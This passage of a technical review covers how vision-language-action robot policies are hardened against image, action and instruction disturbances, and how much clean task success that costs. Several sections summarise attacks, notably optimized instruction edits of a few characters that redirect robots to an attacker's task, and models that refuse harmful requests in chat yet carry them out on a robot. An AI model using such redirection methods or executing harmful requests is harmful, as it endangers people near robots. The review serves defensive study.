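On the Long suite, RobustVLA raised π0's average by 19.6 points. The gain there was about 40 points for image disturbances but only 8 for action noise. Across all four suites, the gain for image disturbances was 27 points.

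### Choosing disturbances against drawing them at random

Guo and colleagues also trained versions of π0 without some parts of the method. The table below shows the average for each group of disturbances, and the last column also includes the instruction disturbances.

| Training | No disturbance | Action | Image | Environment | All 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.0% | 44.5% | 62.6% | 74.8% | 62.6% |
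| Random input disturbances | 94.8% | 44.3% | 69.9% | 67.2% | 61.8% |
| Action errors only | 96.0% | 52.8% | 62.0% | 74.9% | 64.8% |
| Input disturbances only | 94.9% | 48.5% | 87.0% | 74.0% | 71.7% |
| Everything except the bandit rule | 94.9% | 53.3% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 69.3% |
| Full RobustVLA | 95.5% | 53.3% | 90.0% | 76.9% | 76.6% |

Training on chosen input disturbances did about ten points better than training on random ones, which supports choosing the disturbances. But the better version used a search for harmful pixel changes as well as the bandit rule, so the bandit rule may not explain the whole gain. The random version may also have been a weak baseline. It did worse than ordinary training when tested under colour changes and motion blur, whereas random colour augmentation worked well for Watanabe and colleagues.

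Removing only the bandit rule gives a cleaner comparison. This lowered average success by 7.3 points, with the largest losses on rotated images (about 24 points) and shifted images (about 30 points). Changing how much the rule explores, or how quickly it discounts older results, moved the image average by less than a point.

Guo and colleagues argue that robustness in one part of the policy also helps the others. Their results support this only from inputs to actions. Training on input disturbances alone raised success under action noise by four points, perhaps because the policy had learned to cope with less familiar images. Training on action errors alone doubled success with dead pixels but lowered it for rotated, shifted and recoloured images, so average success across the image disturbances did not improve.

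### Trials with 25 to 100 demonstrations

The largest gains came on a physical FR5 arm. Guo and colleagues trained π0 on 25 demonstrations for each of four tasks, such as picking up a bowl or putting bread on a plate. Without disturbances, every policy completed all its runs. The researchers then tested four kinds of disturbance. They miscalibrated the motors and interfered with the control signals, added a neon light and irrelevant objects, corrupted the camera images digitally, and passed spoken instructions through speech recognition. Over ten trials per task for each kind, RobustVLA's success rate was 65.6 percentage points higher than ordinary π0's.

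A small training set could explain much of that gap, because a policy with few examples tends to depend on their exact details. In the version published at the ICLR 2026 conference, Guo and colleagues therefore report results with more demonstrations of the bowl task:

| Demonstrations | π0 | RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 37.5% | 92.5% |
| 50 | 60.0% | 92.5% |
| 100 | 65.0% | 95.0% |

More demonstrations helped π0, but most of the benefit came from the first 25 extra ones. RobustVLA did better with 25 demonstrations than π0 did with 100. Each result appears to come from 40 trials, so a 30-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

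RobustVLA probably faced milder disturbances on the physical robot than in simulation. It succeeded in 92.5% of the 40 physical trials, failing only three, so it must have completed at least seven of the ten trials with disturbed actions, compared with 53.3% in simulation. The bowl task may also be easier than many LIBERO tasks.

None of these trials, in simulation or on the arm, used a patch optimized against the policy. Dead pixels cover 10% of the image, twice the area of the usual patch, but they are placed at random, and random patterns do far less harm than optimized ones. RobustVLA trains on optimized changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, but this may not protect against a patch, and Guo and colleagues did not test the finished policy against either kind of optimized change. The results are evidence that the policy is reliable under faults and wear, but they don't show that it is secure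 against an attacker.

### RoVLA: chosen changes to the features

Searching for harmful pixel changes requires backpropagating through the vision encoder. *RoVLA* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by disturbing the visual features that the action generator receives and the robot's readings of its own position. Its policy combines a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model with a flow-matching action generator.

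In flow matching, the correct direction $A-\epsilon$ is the same at every stage between noise and action. RoVLA computes the network's output at two random stages, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, and penalizes the difference:

$$L_{\text{stage}}=\big\|v_\theta(A^{\tau_1},o)-v_\theta(A^{\tau_2},o)\big\|^2$$

It then moves the features $z$ one step in the direction that most increases this disagreement:

$$\tilde z=z+\eta\,\frac{\nabla_z L_{\text{stage}}}{\|\nabla_z L_{\text{stage}}\|},\qquad \eta=\min(0.01,\ 0.03\,\|z\|)$$

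Training pushes the output for $\tilde z$ towards both the demonstrated action and the output for the undisturbed features. RoVLA also draws each instruction from about 15 paraphrases written by a language model.

The search looks for disagreement between stages rather than wrong actions, so it can miss a change that makes the network consistently wrong. The step is also probably tiny. A list of 1,000 features of typical size 0.1 has a length of about 3.2, so a step of 0.01 would change it by 0.3%.

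Luo and colleagues tested the method on LIBERO-Plus, which extends LIBERO with 10,300 test cases covering seven kinds of change. The table shows policies trained on the benchmark's own set of varied demonstrations.

| Added to ordinary training | Reworded instructions | New camera position | New starting pose of the arm | All seven kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.5% | 94.2% | 32.4% | 77.1% |
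| Stage penalty | 68.4% | 94.6% | 32.5% | 78.2% |
| Stage penalty and paraphrases | 89.5% | 93.7% | 30.6% | 80.5% |
| Stage penalty and chosen changes | 69.6% | 95.3% | 35.6% | 79.0% |
| All three | 91.5% | 96.6% | 32.0% | 82.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from the paraphrases, which involve no search. The chosen changes added 0.8 points without paraphrases and 1.5 points with them. When Luo and colleagues trained on ordinary LIBERO demonstrations instead, the full method raised the average from 71.6% to 74.3%, and only the score on reworded instructions changed by more than two points.

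Changing the arm's starting pose remained by far the hardest test. Like action noise in RobustVLA, it puts the robot in states that few demonstrations cover, and the policy does not learn what to do there from small changes to recorded examples.

On a physical Franka arm, the full method completed 60% of 50 runs, compared with 38% for the same network without the additions. Luo and colleagues do not describe any disturbances in these trials, so the result reflects ordinary task success more than robustness.

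### StableVLA: a different projector instead of disturbed data

No training set can include every disturbance, and a policy may memorize the kinds of noise it was trained on. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore leave blur, noise and weather effects out of training in *StableVLA*. They instead change the projector, the small network between the vision encoder and the language model, after finding that it seemed to magnify the effect of noisy images.

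An ordinary projector converts each image tile separately. StableVLA adds a second path that compares the feature channels, meaning the individual numbers in each tile's vector, across the whole image:

$$Z=\text{MLP}(X)+\tanh(\lambda)\ V\,\sigma\big(s\,Q^{\top}K\big)$$

$X$ contains the features of all tiles, and $\text{MLP}$ is the ordinary projector. $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are versions of $X$, and $Q^{\top}K$ measures how strongly each pair of channels varies together. The sigmoid $\sigma$, with a learned scale $s$, turns each result into a gate between 0 and 1. $\lambda$ sets the strength of the new path. Fu and colleagues reason that an object affects many channels together but sensor noise does not, so the gates should be near 0 for noise.

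Their printed formula does not quite do this, because a pair of unrelated channels gives $\sigma(0)=0.5$, which leaves the gate half open. The derivation in their appendix includes a threshold that could close the gate, but the projector formula omits it. The explanation for the improvement is therefore less certain than the improvement itself.

The table shows average success over the four LIBERO suites under 18 or 19 kinds of image corruption, at the three strongest of five levels. VLA-Adapter is the policy that Fu and colleagues modified.

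| Policy | Parameters | No corruption | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | 0.5 billion | 96.2% | 76.9% | 58.3% | 40.3% |
| StableVLA | 0.5 billion | 96.7% | 89.1% | 80.8% | 67.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7 billion | 95.6% | 86.0% | 74.9% | 58.9% |
| π0.5 | 3 billion | 96.8% | 87.2% | 78.9% | 62.7% |

StableVLA did best at every level of corruption, and its average success without corruption did not drop. It still failed under some corruptions. Under the strongest Gaussian blur, it completed only 2.4% of Object runs and 2.8% of Long runs.

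The new projector may not account for all of the improvement. Fu and colleagues trained StableVLA themselves, with mild cropping and colour changes and settings adjusted for each suite, but used the released VLA-Adapter models for comparison on LIBERO. Better evidence comes from a version of their own network with a different gate function. It averaged 62.8% under corruption instead of 79.1%, so the gate's design clearly matters.

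In tests on a physical two-armed robot, digital noise and blur were added to the images, or the lens was smeared with oil or covered with plastic. Success rates fell by an average of 16 percentage points for StableVLA, 36 for VLA-Adapter and 34 for π0.5. But π0.5 had started at 82.5% and StableVLA at 60%, so despite its larger drop, π0.5 still completed slightly more of the disturbed runs, about 48% against 44%.

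Fu and colleagues did not test optimized patches either. A filter that removes unrelated changes might let a patch through, because an attacker can optimize the patch's pixels together to produce changes that resemble those from a real object.

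## Manipulated and reworded instructions

RobustVLA and RoVLA train a policy to keep producing the demonstrated action when the instruction changes. Whether this is the right target depends on how the change affects the instruction's meaning. If someone rewords the instruction without changing the task, the demonstrated action is still correct. If an attacker alters the text to make the robot do something else, the correct action is the one the user originally wanted, provided the policy can still tell what that was. If the user clearly asks for something harmful, such as putting a power bank on a stove, carrying out the instruction is wrong.

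The attack case depends on how much the attacker can change. Let $B(\ell)$ be the set of texts an attacker can make from the instruction $\ell$. Training every text in $B(\ell)$ towards the action for $\ell$ is consistent only if

$$B(\ell_1)\cap B(\ell_2)=\varnothing$$

for any two instructions that call for different actions in the same scene. An attacker who can change only a few letters of "put the bowl on the stove" leaves enough of the sentence for a policy to recover the task. An attacker who can replace the whole sentence can turn two different commands into the same text, and no training can then teach the policy which one the user gave.

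Attack benchmarks do not always distinguish these cases. *When Alignment Fails* (Yan, Xie and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack suite, *VLA-Fool*, whose text attacks lowered OpenVLA's average success on LIBERO to between 18% and 60%, depending on the attack. Some of these attacks swap a colour or size word, or add a negation. If the text changes from "red" to "blue", a robot that reaches for the blue object has followed its instruction, but the benchmark counts a failure. Training on such examples paired with the original action would teach the policy to ignore colour words, much as random hue changes taught SmolVLA to ignore colour in images.

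The success rates are also rough. Yan and colleagues stopped every run after 200 steps, although runs on the Long suite are normally allowed 520, and their main results include no baseline with unaltered instructions. The percentages are consistent with only 24 to 42 runs per suite.

### What a harmless rewording costs

The released OpenVLA policies for LIBERO learned from ten fixed instructions per suite, one for each task, and the standard test uses the same ten. When Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) replaced each instruction with a paraphrase in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, OpenVLA's success rate on the Spatial suite fell from 85.6% to 47.6% over 250 runs.

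The success rates of OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 fell only on the Goal suite, where only the instruction distinguishes one task from another. To measure how much each policy depends on the instruction, Li and colleagues gave it the instruction for a different task in the same scene. A policy that still completes the original task is ignoring the text and will look perfectly robust to rewording, so any test of rewording needs this check.

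How much a paraphrase lowers performance depends as much on the choice of words as on the policy. Li and colleagues' paraphrases lowered OpenVLA-OFT's score on Goal by 10.4 points, while those in LIBERO-Para, another benchmark, lowered its score by about 33. Li and colleagues preserved every reference to an object, and LIBERO-Para's developers attribute most of their drop to changed object names. In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) found that π0.5 turned on a stove in every run when told to "switch on the stove" but in only 2% of runs when told to "switch on the hot plate". They searched for pairs like this, so the gap is an extreme case.

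Robustness to rewording also differs from robustness to altered images. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) compared six policies whose scores on ordinary LIBERO were within 1.6 points of one another. With reworded instructions, their success rates ranged from 51.2% to 82.2%. The policy with the best average on LIBERO-Plus, which mostly tests changes other than wording, ranked fourth with reworded instructions.

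A policy may fail on a paraphrased instruction even when its language model encodes the task correctly. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examined VLA-Adapter on Goal and found that the language backbone preserved the correct task information, but the part that generates actions mishandled it. If other VLAs fail in the same way, hardening has to change the part that generates actions, and retraining the vision encoder, as EDPA-AF and SARF do, would not help.

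### Training on paraphrases

Li and colleagues added a small set of weights to OpenVLA and trained them for about an hour on the usual demonstrations with paraphrased instructions. Before this training, paraphrasing an instruction lowered success by 38.0 points; afterward, it raised success by 2.0 points. A control policy trained the same way on the original instructions still lost 32.0 points when instructions were paraphrased, so the improvement came from the new wordings rather than the extra training. The benefit extended to phrasings left out of training, and the policy depended on its instruction as much as before.

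In other policies too, training on varied text evidently improves how the policy handles text and little else. *CoTinyVLA* (2026) trained its policy on 20 paraphrases of each instruction. Leaving them out lowered success on reworded instructions by 12.3 points but had no effect on the benchmark's six other kinds of change. Paraphrases also produced most of RoVLA's gain.

The drop in clean success can be small. *Measuring Language Transfer in Robot Policies* (2026) added Greek instructions to the training of a policy that had learned only English. Success in Greek rose by 39.6 points, while success in English fell by 1.8. Training on seven Greek phrasings per task instead of one roughly halved the drop in success caused by unfamiliar wording. Updating the text encoder during training made the policy worse in both languages, which suggests that training on a small robot dataset can damage the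 encoder's existing language ability.

All of these methods are domain randomization applied to text, and some wordings can still hurt performance after such training. Watts and Cui studied a version of π0 that had already been trained on rephrased instructions. That training improved success on natural requests by about 20% in relative terms, yet changing a single word or phrase could still shift the success rate by as much as 61 percentage points. A developer could instead compute the loss for ten paraphrases and train on the one with the highest loss, as Engstrom and colleagues did with rotated images. This would require more passes through the network but no gradients through the text.

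A worst-case search would, however, make mislabelled paraphrases more harmful. Li and colleagues had one language model write their test paraphrases and another check that the meaning stayed the same. One of the researchers then judged that 78 of the 240 changed the task. Excluding those did not materially change the measured effect of rewording, but in training each one would pair an instruction with the wrong action. The search would tend to select these examples, just as it would tend to select hue changes that make the blue ball look red.

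### Rewording the instruction at run time

It might seem easier to leave the policy alone and query it with several paraphrases at once. Li and colleagues explain why this does not work well. Let $a^*$ be a correct action, $b_k$ the systematic error that paraphrase $k$ causes, and $\varepsilon_k$ a random error. The average of $K$ actions, $\bar A$, then has an expected squared error of

$$\mathbb{E}\|\bar A-a^*\|^2=\Big\|\frac1K\sum_k b_k\Big\|^2+\frac1{K^2}\sum_k\mathbb{E}\|\varepsilon_k\|^2$$

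Averaging the actions produced from several paraphrases reduces random error but not error that the paraphrases share. If the correct value is 0.50 and three paraphrases lead to 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35, the average is off by 0.20. Instead of averaging, the researchers ran the action closest to the others. OpenVLA completed 53.2% of runs with three paraphrases, compared with 47.6% with one paraphrase and 85.6% with the original instruction.

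Watts and Cui had more success with rewriting the instruction once, before the robot moves. They measured how π0 performed with thousands of phrasings, and a language model condensed the results into 10 to 20 rules, such as keeping the word "plate" rather than using "dish". On tasks that had not contributed to the rules, rewriting instructions this way raised π0's success rate by only four to seven percentage points from about 25%, a relative gain of 16% to 27%. On π0.5, success on familiar tasks rose from 93.6% to 97.8%. All tests were in simulation.

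### RobustVLA's mixed results

Guo and colleagues tested RobustVLA with three kinds of altered instruction. They call one kind "adversarial prompts", but it consists mostly of filler, typing errors and distracting remarks, and they did not use a search to optimize the text against the policy.

| Change to the instruction | π0 | π0 with RobustVLA | OpenVLA | OpenVLA with RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
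| Synonyms | about 78% | 91.3% | 57.7% | 58.7% |
| Different sentence structure | 84.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 76.1% |
| "Adversarial prompts" | 79.2% | 80.2% | 49.3% | 64.5% |

(The approximate figure for π0 follows from the averages over all 17 disturbances.)

On π0, RobustVLA helped considerably with rewording but hardly at all with adversarial prompts, with almost no loss of clean success. OpenVLA showed the opposite pattern, with success rising by 15 points with adversarial prompts and by only one with synonyms, so this kind of training does not consistently cope better with innocent changes than with hostile ones.

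It is also unclear whether the gains come from better handling of language. π0 trained on input disturbances without the action errors scored 82.3% with restructured sentences and 72.2% with adversarial prompts, both below the original policy. BYOVLA, a method that edits distracting regions out of the camera image and leaves the instruction unchanged, reached 69.5% and 62.6% in the same two tests on OpenVLA. Some of RobustVLA's improvement on OpenVLA may likewise come from the policy doing the task more reliably, regardless of wording.

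### Text that redirects the robot

Optimized text can affect a policy far more than a typing error can. In 2025, Jones, Robey and colleagues showed that text added to the instruction could make OpenVLA output low-level actions chosen by the attacker, according to *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues, 2026). The effect lasted for many steps, even as the camera image changed. Yan and colleagues add that text optimized on one model could also work on others.

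A task takes a sequence of different movements that depend on one another, so forcing a particular movement is not enough to complete one. Puthumanaillam and colleagues therefore asked whether an attacker could make the robot finish a different task with an instruction that still reads as the original one. The attacker sets the text once, before the run, and must not mention the other task. The table covers five of the nine policies the researchers tested on LIBERO.

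| Policy | Original task completed under attack | Attacker's task completed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 5.4% | 93.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5.0% | 94.6% |
| π0.5 | 1.6% | 98.1% |
| SmolVLA | 3.9% | 95.3% |
| VLA-0 | 15.6% | 83.7% |

The successful texts differed from the original by only three or four characters on average. VLA-0, which outputs its actions as ordinary text, held up best but still failed most of the time. The attacks also worked on a physical SO-100 arm.

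These rates apply only to cases that favour the attacker. Puthumanaillam and colleagues counted only scenes in which the policy could complete both tasks when asked directly, and their search needed repeated trial runs on the policy.

In π0.5, the harm came mainly from the altered word for the destination. When the researchers restored the network's activations for that word to their normal values, the first actions no longer headed for the attacker's goal. Restoring the activations for ordinary command words such as "put" had little effect.

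Because these texts still read as the original command, a defender could pair them with the original demonstrations and train on them. No published study appears to have done this with a VLA. The available evidence is on correcting the text before it reaches the policy. With π0.5 on the Goal suite, correcting the spelling lowered the attack success rate from 95.1% to 31.8%. Replacing each instruction with the nearest one on a list of known tasks lowered it to 7.4%, and the policy kept 94.2% of its clean success rate.

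The list works because Goal has only ten tasks. A household robot that accepts open-ended requests has no such list, and mapping an unusual but genuine request to the nearest familiar task would make it do the wrong thing. Even with a list, the correction works only if enough of the original command remains in the text.

### Adversarial training on text outside robotics

The closest test of worst-case training on instructions comes from models that answer questions about images. In *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning with an adversary that changes the vectors representing the instruction's words. The simplified objective is

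$$\max_{\theta}\ \min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(\theta,\ e+\delta)\big]$$

where $e$ contains the instruction's vectors, $\delta$ is the adversary's change and $R$ is the reward for a correct answer in the requested format. Vectors can change smoothly, so the adversary can follow a gradient, which is impossible with whole words. The drawback is that $e+\delta$ may not correspond to any real text. The method, PIRL, also penalizes the model for answering differently when the adversary is active.

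On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, switching to unfamiliar prompt templates lowered average accuracy over seven test sets by 2.9 points after ordinary reinforcement learning, by 1.1 after training on five templates, and by 0.1 with PIRL. But PIRL's adversary may have contributed little to this improvement. In a separate comparison on exam questions, the effect of new templates was +0.6 points with the adversary and 0.0 without it, a difference that Tang and colleagues consider within the noise. As with VLAs, varied wording probably provided most of the benefit.

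The adversary also left the image and the question unchanged, so the results give no reason to expect protection against a patch. Waseda, Tejero-de-Pablos and Echizen (2026), in *Multimodal Adversarial Defense for Vision-Language Models by Leveraging One-To-Many Relationships*, attacked images and text together during training. This protected vision-language models significantly better than existing defences that cover only one of the two. They also tried adding more captions per image and more images per caption, and found that the additions should be varied but match each other well and stay close to the original data. A paraphrase that changes the task would not meet the matching requirement.

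Robots probably need training on both altered images and altered instructions. BYOVLA's image editing did not measurably protect π0 against changes outside the image, and CoTinyVLA's paraphrases helped only with changes in wording.

### Requests for harmful acts

Training a policy to take the same action when its input is altered cannot make it safe if the request itself is harmful, because the robot would only carry out the harmful action more reliably under different wordings. Harmful requests need a different training target, such as stopping or returning to a safe position.

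Most VLAs have never learned to refuse. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) notes that the VLAs it studies output only actions, so they cannot refuse in words as a chatbot can. A simple classifier could separate harmful from harmless instructions almost perfectly using the internal activations of the original language and vision-language models. It did much worse using activations from the models after robot training, especially when the instruction only implied the harm.

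Refusals learned in conversation do not carry over reliably to robot control either. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) tested general-purpose multimodal models as robot controllers. Two models refused 76% and 100% of harmful requests in text, but none in 201 trials on a real robot.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *HazardArena*, built pairs of simulated scenes that require nearly the same movement, which is safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. In one pair, the robot puts a power bank on a tray in the safe scene and on a stovetop in the hazardous one. They fine-tuned four VLAs on safe demonstrations only. As the policies got better at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the hazardous ones.

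The researchers then added demonstrations of refusal, in which the arm begins the task and approaches the workspace but returns to a safe position before harm becomes hard to prevent. Training on equal numbers of safe-task and refusal demonstrations lowered hazardous completions on a physical Franka arm from 39.6% to 0.4%. Success on safe tasks stayed about the same, at 46.0% before and 47.4% after.

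This is good evidence that a VLA can learn to refuse familiar hazards, but it may be relying on superficial cues. Chen and colleagues found that when the safe and hazardous versions looked or sounded alike, the policy responded to surface patterns instead of the actual risk. A suitable refusal also depends on what the robot is doing, because an arm that freezes while holding something hot leaves the situation unsafe. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) therefore aims to train policies to suppress prohibited tasks at any stage and to respond in a way that suits the robot's current state.

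## How much ordinary task success is lost

Training a robot to refuse hazardous tasks left its success on safe ones almost unchanged, and most of the other defences also preserved nearly all of the policy's success when it was not under attack. Earlier research had suggested larger losses. An image classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained adversarially lost about eight percentage points of accuracy on clean photographs, and in 2021 a group of roboticists argued that adversarial training was not ready for robots.

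### Why researchers expected a cost

The argument that robustness costs accuracy has three premises:

1. Some features that help a network predict correctly are fragile, meaning that an attacker can reverse them with small changes to the input.
2. Adversarial training makes the network stop using those features.
3. Without them, the network does worse on ordinary data.

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that the loss of ordinary accuracy can be unavoidable even with unlimited training data. Their example task is to predict a label $y$, which is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals $y$ in, say, 95% of cases and $-y$ in the rest. Each of many weak features follows a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1. With 10,000 weak features and $\eta = 0.03$, any one of them predicts the label correctly only 51% of the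 time, but their average is right 99.9% of the time.

An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can move the mean of each weak feature from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, and a classifier that averages the weak features is then wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, because a change of 0.06 cannot turn +1 into −1.

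No classifier can have both the high clean accuracy and the robustness. To reach 99% on clean inputs, it has to be right in at least four fifths of the cases where the strong feature is wrong, which means trusting the weak features over the strong one. Under attack, an input with a correct strong feature looks just like a clean input from the other class with a wrong strong feature. The classifier therefore mislabels at least four fifths of these inputs, and its accuracy under attack is at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 19%. If the strong feature is right with probability $p$ and the classifier's clean error rate is $\delta$, the general result is

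$$\text{accuracy under attack}\ \le\ \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

Tsipras and colleagues also found that with few training examples, adversarial training sometimes raised clean accuracy instead of lowering it, apparently because the attacked examples act as extra data.

If a cost is unavoidable, a designer may at least want to control it. TRADES, a method from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019; not the SARF team), does so with a single weight $\beta$:

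$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[L(f_\theta(x),y)+\beta\max_{x'}D\big(f_\theta(x),f_\theta(x')\big)\Big]$$

The first term rewards correct answers on clean inputs. The second penalizes the largest difference $D$ between the network's output for a clean input $x$ and for a permitted altered version $x'$. On CIFAR-10, increasing $\beta$ from 1 to 6 raised accuracy under attack from 49.1% to 56.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 88.6% to 84.9%.

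EDPA-AF has much the same structure, with one term for clean images and one for patched images, although it compares features instead of final outputs. Guo and colleagues say RobustVLA also uses the TRADES objective, but its terms for disturbed inputs compare the output with the demonstrated action instead of the output for the clean input.

### The case against adversarial training for robots

Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) applied the argument to robots in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*. A robot's errors affect what happens next, whereas a classifier that loses a few points of accuracy mislabels a few more pictures. They argued that adversarially trained controllers tend to make brief errors, persistent errors, and errors that occur only under certain conditions, and supported this with experiments on a robot-learning task.

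A follow-up, *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022), tested newer training techniques on autonomous driving, mobile robot navigation and gesture recognition. The techniques improved the trade-off somewhat, but the loss of ordinary accuracy still outweighed the gain in robustness by a factor of about ten.

Both papers predate the VLAs discussed here, which start from large pretrained networks, and most VLA defences assume a different attacker. The papers' conclusion may therefore not apply to VLAs. Comparing task success without an attack before and after hardening would test whether it does.

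### Clean success before and after

The first table covers policies tested on the tasks they were hardened on.

| Method | Policy | Test | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDPA-AF | OpenVLA | Spatial | 85.9% | 82.1% | −3.8 |
| EDPA-AF | OpenVLA | Object | 88.0% | 82.7% | −5.3 |
| EDPA-AF | OpenVLA | Goal | 73.1% | 77.2% | +4.1 |
| EDPA-AF | OpenVLA | Long | 51.9% | 51.0% | −0.9 |
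| SARF | OpenVLA | Average of four suites | 76.8% | 76.5% | −0.3 |
| RobustVLA | π0 | LIBERO average | 96.0% | 95.5% | −0.5 |

The EDPA-AF figures come from Xu and colleagues, who put the average loss at 1.6 points, although their own results give 1.5.

Zhang and colleagues also measured task success without attacks in their study of copied encoder updates. Their results can be used to compare hardening a policy on its own tasks with copying in updates learned on other tasks.

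| Policy | Suite | No hardening | EDPA-AF on the target suite | SN-TRV | Spatial update alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Goal | 79.2% | 77.2% | 74.4% | 70.4% |
| OpenVLA | Long | 53.8% | 51.0% | 52.2% | 46.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Goal | 97.2% | 96.4% | 97.2% | 93.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Long | 93.2% | 92.6% | 92.4% | 90.2% |
| π0 | Goal | 93.8% | 92.2% | 92.8% | 87.6% |
| π0 | Long | 81.0% | 78.6% | 75.8% | 71.0% |
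| Average | | 83.0% | 81.3% | 80.8% | 76.4% |

(For π0, the EDPA-AF policy trained on all four suites.)

The two tables differ on Goal. Xu and colleagues found that EDPA-AF raised OpenVLA's clean success by 4.1 points, while the second table shows a 2.0-point loss. The hardened policy scores 77.2% in both, but the unhardened policy scores 73.1% in the first and 79.2% in the second. *OpenVLA* also reported 79.2%, which suggests that the 73.1% baseline was unusually low and that the gain is not a real benefit of hardening.

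The loss of 2.0 points is not reliable either. EDPA-AF's clean results for OpenVLA on Goal and Long are identical to the decimal in the two papers, but its results under attack differ by a factor of two or three. Zhang and colleagues probably took the clean numbers from the earlier paper. If so, the comparison is between one laboratory's baseline and another's hardened policy.

Baselines for π0 differ even more. On Long, the unhardened policy completed 81.0% of runs in Zhang and colleagues' tests but only 59.2% in Xu and colleagues'. Even if hardening lowered Zhang and colleagues' result by five points, it would still be far above Xu and colleagues' baseline.

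### Which differences are larger than chance

A success rate $s$ measured over $n$ independent runs has a standard error of $\sqrt{s(1-s)/n}$. For the difference between two policies with success rates $s_1$ and $s_2$, it is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_2(1-s_2)}{n}}$$

If the policies were equally good, the measured difference would exceed 1.96 standard errors only about 5% of the time. The table gives that threshold in percentage points.

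| Success rate | Standard error of one rate, 500 runs | Threshold, 500 runs per policy | Threshold, 1,500 runs per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.2 | 6.2 | 3.6 |
| 75% | 1.9 | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| 85% | 1.6 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| 95% | 1.0 | 2.7 | 1.6 |

Xu and colleagues ran each policy 1,500 times per suite, so the losses on Spatial and Object are probably real, and so is the gap on Goal, whatever its cause. The difference on Long could easily be due to chance. The average loss of 1.5 points could be anywhere from about zero to three. The true range is probably wider, because repeating an evaluation with the same starting layouts adds less information than using new ones.

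Each figure in the second table comes from 500 runs. None of the six losses from direct hardening with EDPA-AF exceeds its threshold, but all six are losses, with an average of 1.7 points. A small real cost is therefore more likely than none. SN-TRV's average loss was 2.2 points. Its largest, the fall from 81.0% to 75.8% for π0 on Long, is right at the threshold:

$$1.96\times\sqrt{\frac{0.81\times0.19+0.758\times0.242}{500}}\approx 5.1\ \text{points}$$

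With so many comparisons, we would expect an occasional borderline result. The loss is clearer for the Spatial update alone, which lowered task success by 6.6 points on average, and five of its six losses exceed the threshold.

SARF's losses, by contrast, are smaller than chance variation would normally produce. Zhang and colleagues report losses of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4 points on the four suites. They don't give the number of runs, but if one policy were tested twice, each time on 500 fresh starting layouts, its two scores would typically differ by about two points. SARF's policy and the baseline may have started from the same layouts and acted almost identically; otherwise, such close agreement on all four suites would be very unlikely.

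Researchers can detect smaller differences if they test the original and hardened policies on identical starting layouts and record the outcome of each run. Suppose that, out of 500 runs, hardening turns 20 successes into failures and 10 failures into successes. Clean success falls by 2 points, with a standard error of about √30/500, or 1.1 points. This is roughly half the standard error that the formula for separate runs gives at 85% success. Published tables of averages lack the run-by-run outcomes needed for this calculation. *VLA-Retain* (2026), a benchmark that compares five VLAs before and after fine-tuning on altered images, runs both versions of each policy on identical episodes.

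Testing a policy more times cannot remove the variation between one training run and the next. Guo and colleagues tried four settings of the bandit rule that picks RobustVLA's disturbances. Average success under image disturbances stayed between 89.3% and 90.7%, but clean success ranged from 93.8% to 96.2%. That range is nearly five times RobustVLA's reported loss of 0.5 points, so the loss is weak evidence of the method's effect. A proper measurement would require training several copies of the policy with RobustVLA and several without it, then comparing the two groups' average clean success.

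### Colour, where the argument holds

A robot can use colour to tell a red ball from a blue one, but an attacker can use a lamp to change their apparent colour. Watanabe and colleagues trained a SmolVLA policy on random hues, a form of colour augmentation, and it could no longer reliably pick the right ball.

The LIBERO results showed little sign of this. Of the three suites tested, only Long had a drop in clean success (8.2 points) that was unlikely to be due to chance.

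This weakens the evidence for every other method in this section. A small loss of clean success means the policy kept the features its test tasks require, but it could still have lost others that matter to users.

### Why most other losses are small

The usual patch covers only 5% of the image, so it leaves the policy more usable information than the attack in Tsipras and colleagues' example, which shifts every feature. If an attacker overwrote 5% of the 10,000 weak features in that example, and the classifier could identify and ignore them, its accuracy would fall from 99.87% to 99.83%. With no attack, it would lose no accuracy. A network might learn to ignore patches in a similar way because they are conspicuous. EDPA-AF made random-noise patches almost harmless to OpenVLA, which fits this explanation, though optimized patches remained much more damaging.

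Matching the original encoder's features also helps a great deal in preserving clean success. EDPA-AF and SARF both penalize the new encoder when its features depart from the old one's. When Zhang and colleagues trained SARF without this penalty, clean success on Spatial was 68.4%, compared with 85.8% for the original policy. The remaining attention and geometry losses did not keep the encoder compatible with the frozen backbone.

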